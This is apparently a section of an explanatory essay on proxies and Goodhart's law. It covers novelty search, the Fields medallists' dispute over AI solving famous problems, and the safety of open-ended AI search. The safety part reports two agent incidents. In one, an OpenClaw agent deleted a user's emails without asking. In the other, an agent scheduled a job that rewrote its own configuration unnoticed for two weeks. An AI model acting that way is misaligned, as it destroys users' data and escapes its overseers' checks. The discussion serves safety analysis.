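A defender of novelty search can reply that no real agent has the computing power to plan perfectly, since it would have to work out the consequences of every possible experiment. When computation is limited, a simple rule such as "prefer what is new" may do better than a plan. Evolution has produced very successful organisms, from bacteria to humans, without making any of them a perfectly consistent planner. An agent also has to be able to work out that novelty search is a good idea before it can choose to run one.

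The sceptic seems right that the maze experiments don't show that goals handicap agents that plan. The bird gained nothing from its extra reward once it could plan eight steps ahead. But its world had only nine squares, and nobody can plan the invention of a new technology that way. Lehman and Stanley's experiments can't show which approach is better on such problems, because they didn't include a planner given the same amount of computation.

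Even if planners seek new things, they do so to gain information, not for novelty itself, so a good planner would soon stop watching a screen of static.

### When the stated goal is itself a proxy

A maze's designer wants only for the exit to be reached, so checking whether it was reached measures the goal exactly. In other fields, the stated goal may itself be a proxy. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) published a statement on 11 September that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed. According to Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, it appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

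The medallists object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, and mathematicians then spent years explaining and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. AI systems can now produce the solution without that process. This resembles causal Goodhart, because the solution no longer has to come from human understanding.

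The medallists also claim that mass-produced answers could damage understanding, not just fail to add to it. They argue that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work, and that new ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them and pass them on. These mechanisms are plausible, but the statement contains no evidence that understanding has already declined.

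In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) disagrees about which is the proxy, solving problems or understanding. Some mathematicians mainly want to understand and solve problems to get there, while others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and seek understanding because it helps. For the second group, solving a famous problem can be the true objective.

Gowers does agree that people learn from attempting a problem even if they fail. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third, and began studying the gaps between cubes. The gaps between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. Gowers didn't prove the theorem, but understood such sequences much better when they came up in class. An ambitious goal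 can lead people to useful stepping stones even if they never reach it, which is a reason not to abandon such goals altogether.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before, and that learning that a celebrated problem is easy for a machine is itself a discovery. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, points out that universities and journals rewarded mathematicians for producing papers long before AI. Doğan finds it strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for being good at producing results.

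Doğan's point fits Goodhart's law well. Mathematics has used much the same proxy for decades, and AI has greatly increased how hard people can optimize for it. A better final check on the stated goal wouldn't help here, because confirming by computer that a proof is correct doesn't show whether anybody has learned anything from it.

### The safety of open-ended search

An open-ended search has no final target, so it is even harder to say what to check its results against. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish between the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the incentives of the agents it produces. As an example, they imagine that the purpose of biological evolution was to create beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, while the agents it produced have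 their own incentives, such as hunger. Hunger once helped people survive, but in rich countries it now contributes to obesity.

In open-ended search, the designer deliberately creates a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive, which would usually be a mistake in ordinary training. The gap exists because the incentive is a guess about what will eventually lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this makes the results harder to control.

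A gap between what an agent was selected for and what it pursues can be welcome. Evolution favoured people's ability to reason because it helped them survive, but people use it to pursue justice and love instead of having as many children as possible. The human example gives little reassurance about other agents, which might depart from their incentives in other ways.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make a more formal argument. They adopt the definition by Hughes and colleagues, under which an open-ended system will always produce something harder to predict later on. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from a future product A, and let ε be the most harm that is acceptable. A safety check at time t can then mislead because

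Rₜ(A) ≤ ε but Rₜ(A′) > ε

for some later product A′. Passing one check therefore doesn't show that the system will stay safe.

This is a good reason for repeated checks, but something hard to predict isn't necessarily dangerous. The coin-flip counter described earlier meets both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions and is harmless, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment doesn't follow from those conditions alone. The learnability condition even helps a little, because an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given future product. A check shortly before each release should therefore work better than a single early one, though the condition doesn't limit how large the remaining error can be.

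Sheth and colleagues take their real examples from agents that are not fully open-ended. One agent built with the software OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after the software dropped an instruction to ask first while shortening the agent's working memory. This failure was serious, but it had nothing to do with a reward for novelty. Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This case is closer to what Sheth and colleagues fear, because an early check could not have covered instructions the agent had not yet written.

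Hughes and colleagues, who want to see open-ended systems built, describe open-ended search as an ambitious form of exploration. They hope that reinforcement learning methods for safe exploration and for limiting an agent's impact will carry over. However, such limits can also prevent discovery. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty keeps an agent close to familiar behaviour, so a strict enough version would stop an open-ended search from finding anything new. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this trade-off to choosing between a society that shares all its research, including research on weapons, and one where a central agency decides what scientists may study. They leave the right balance open.

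Whether a proxy helps also depends on whether testing candidates is harmless, because a final check can reject a bad candidate but can't undo what it did during the test. Lehman and Stanley could let thousands of simulated robots drive into walls and keep the one that got through. Hughes and colleagues warn that the danger grows when an open-ended system acts directly in its environment.
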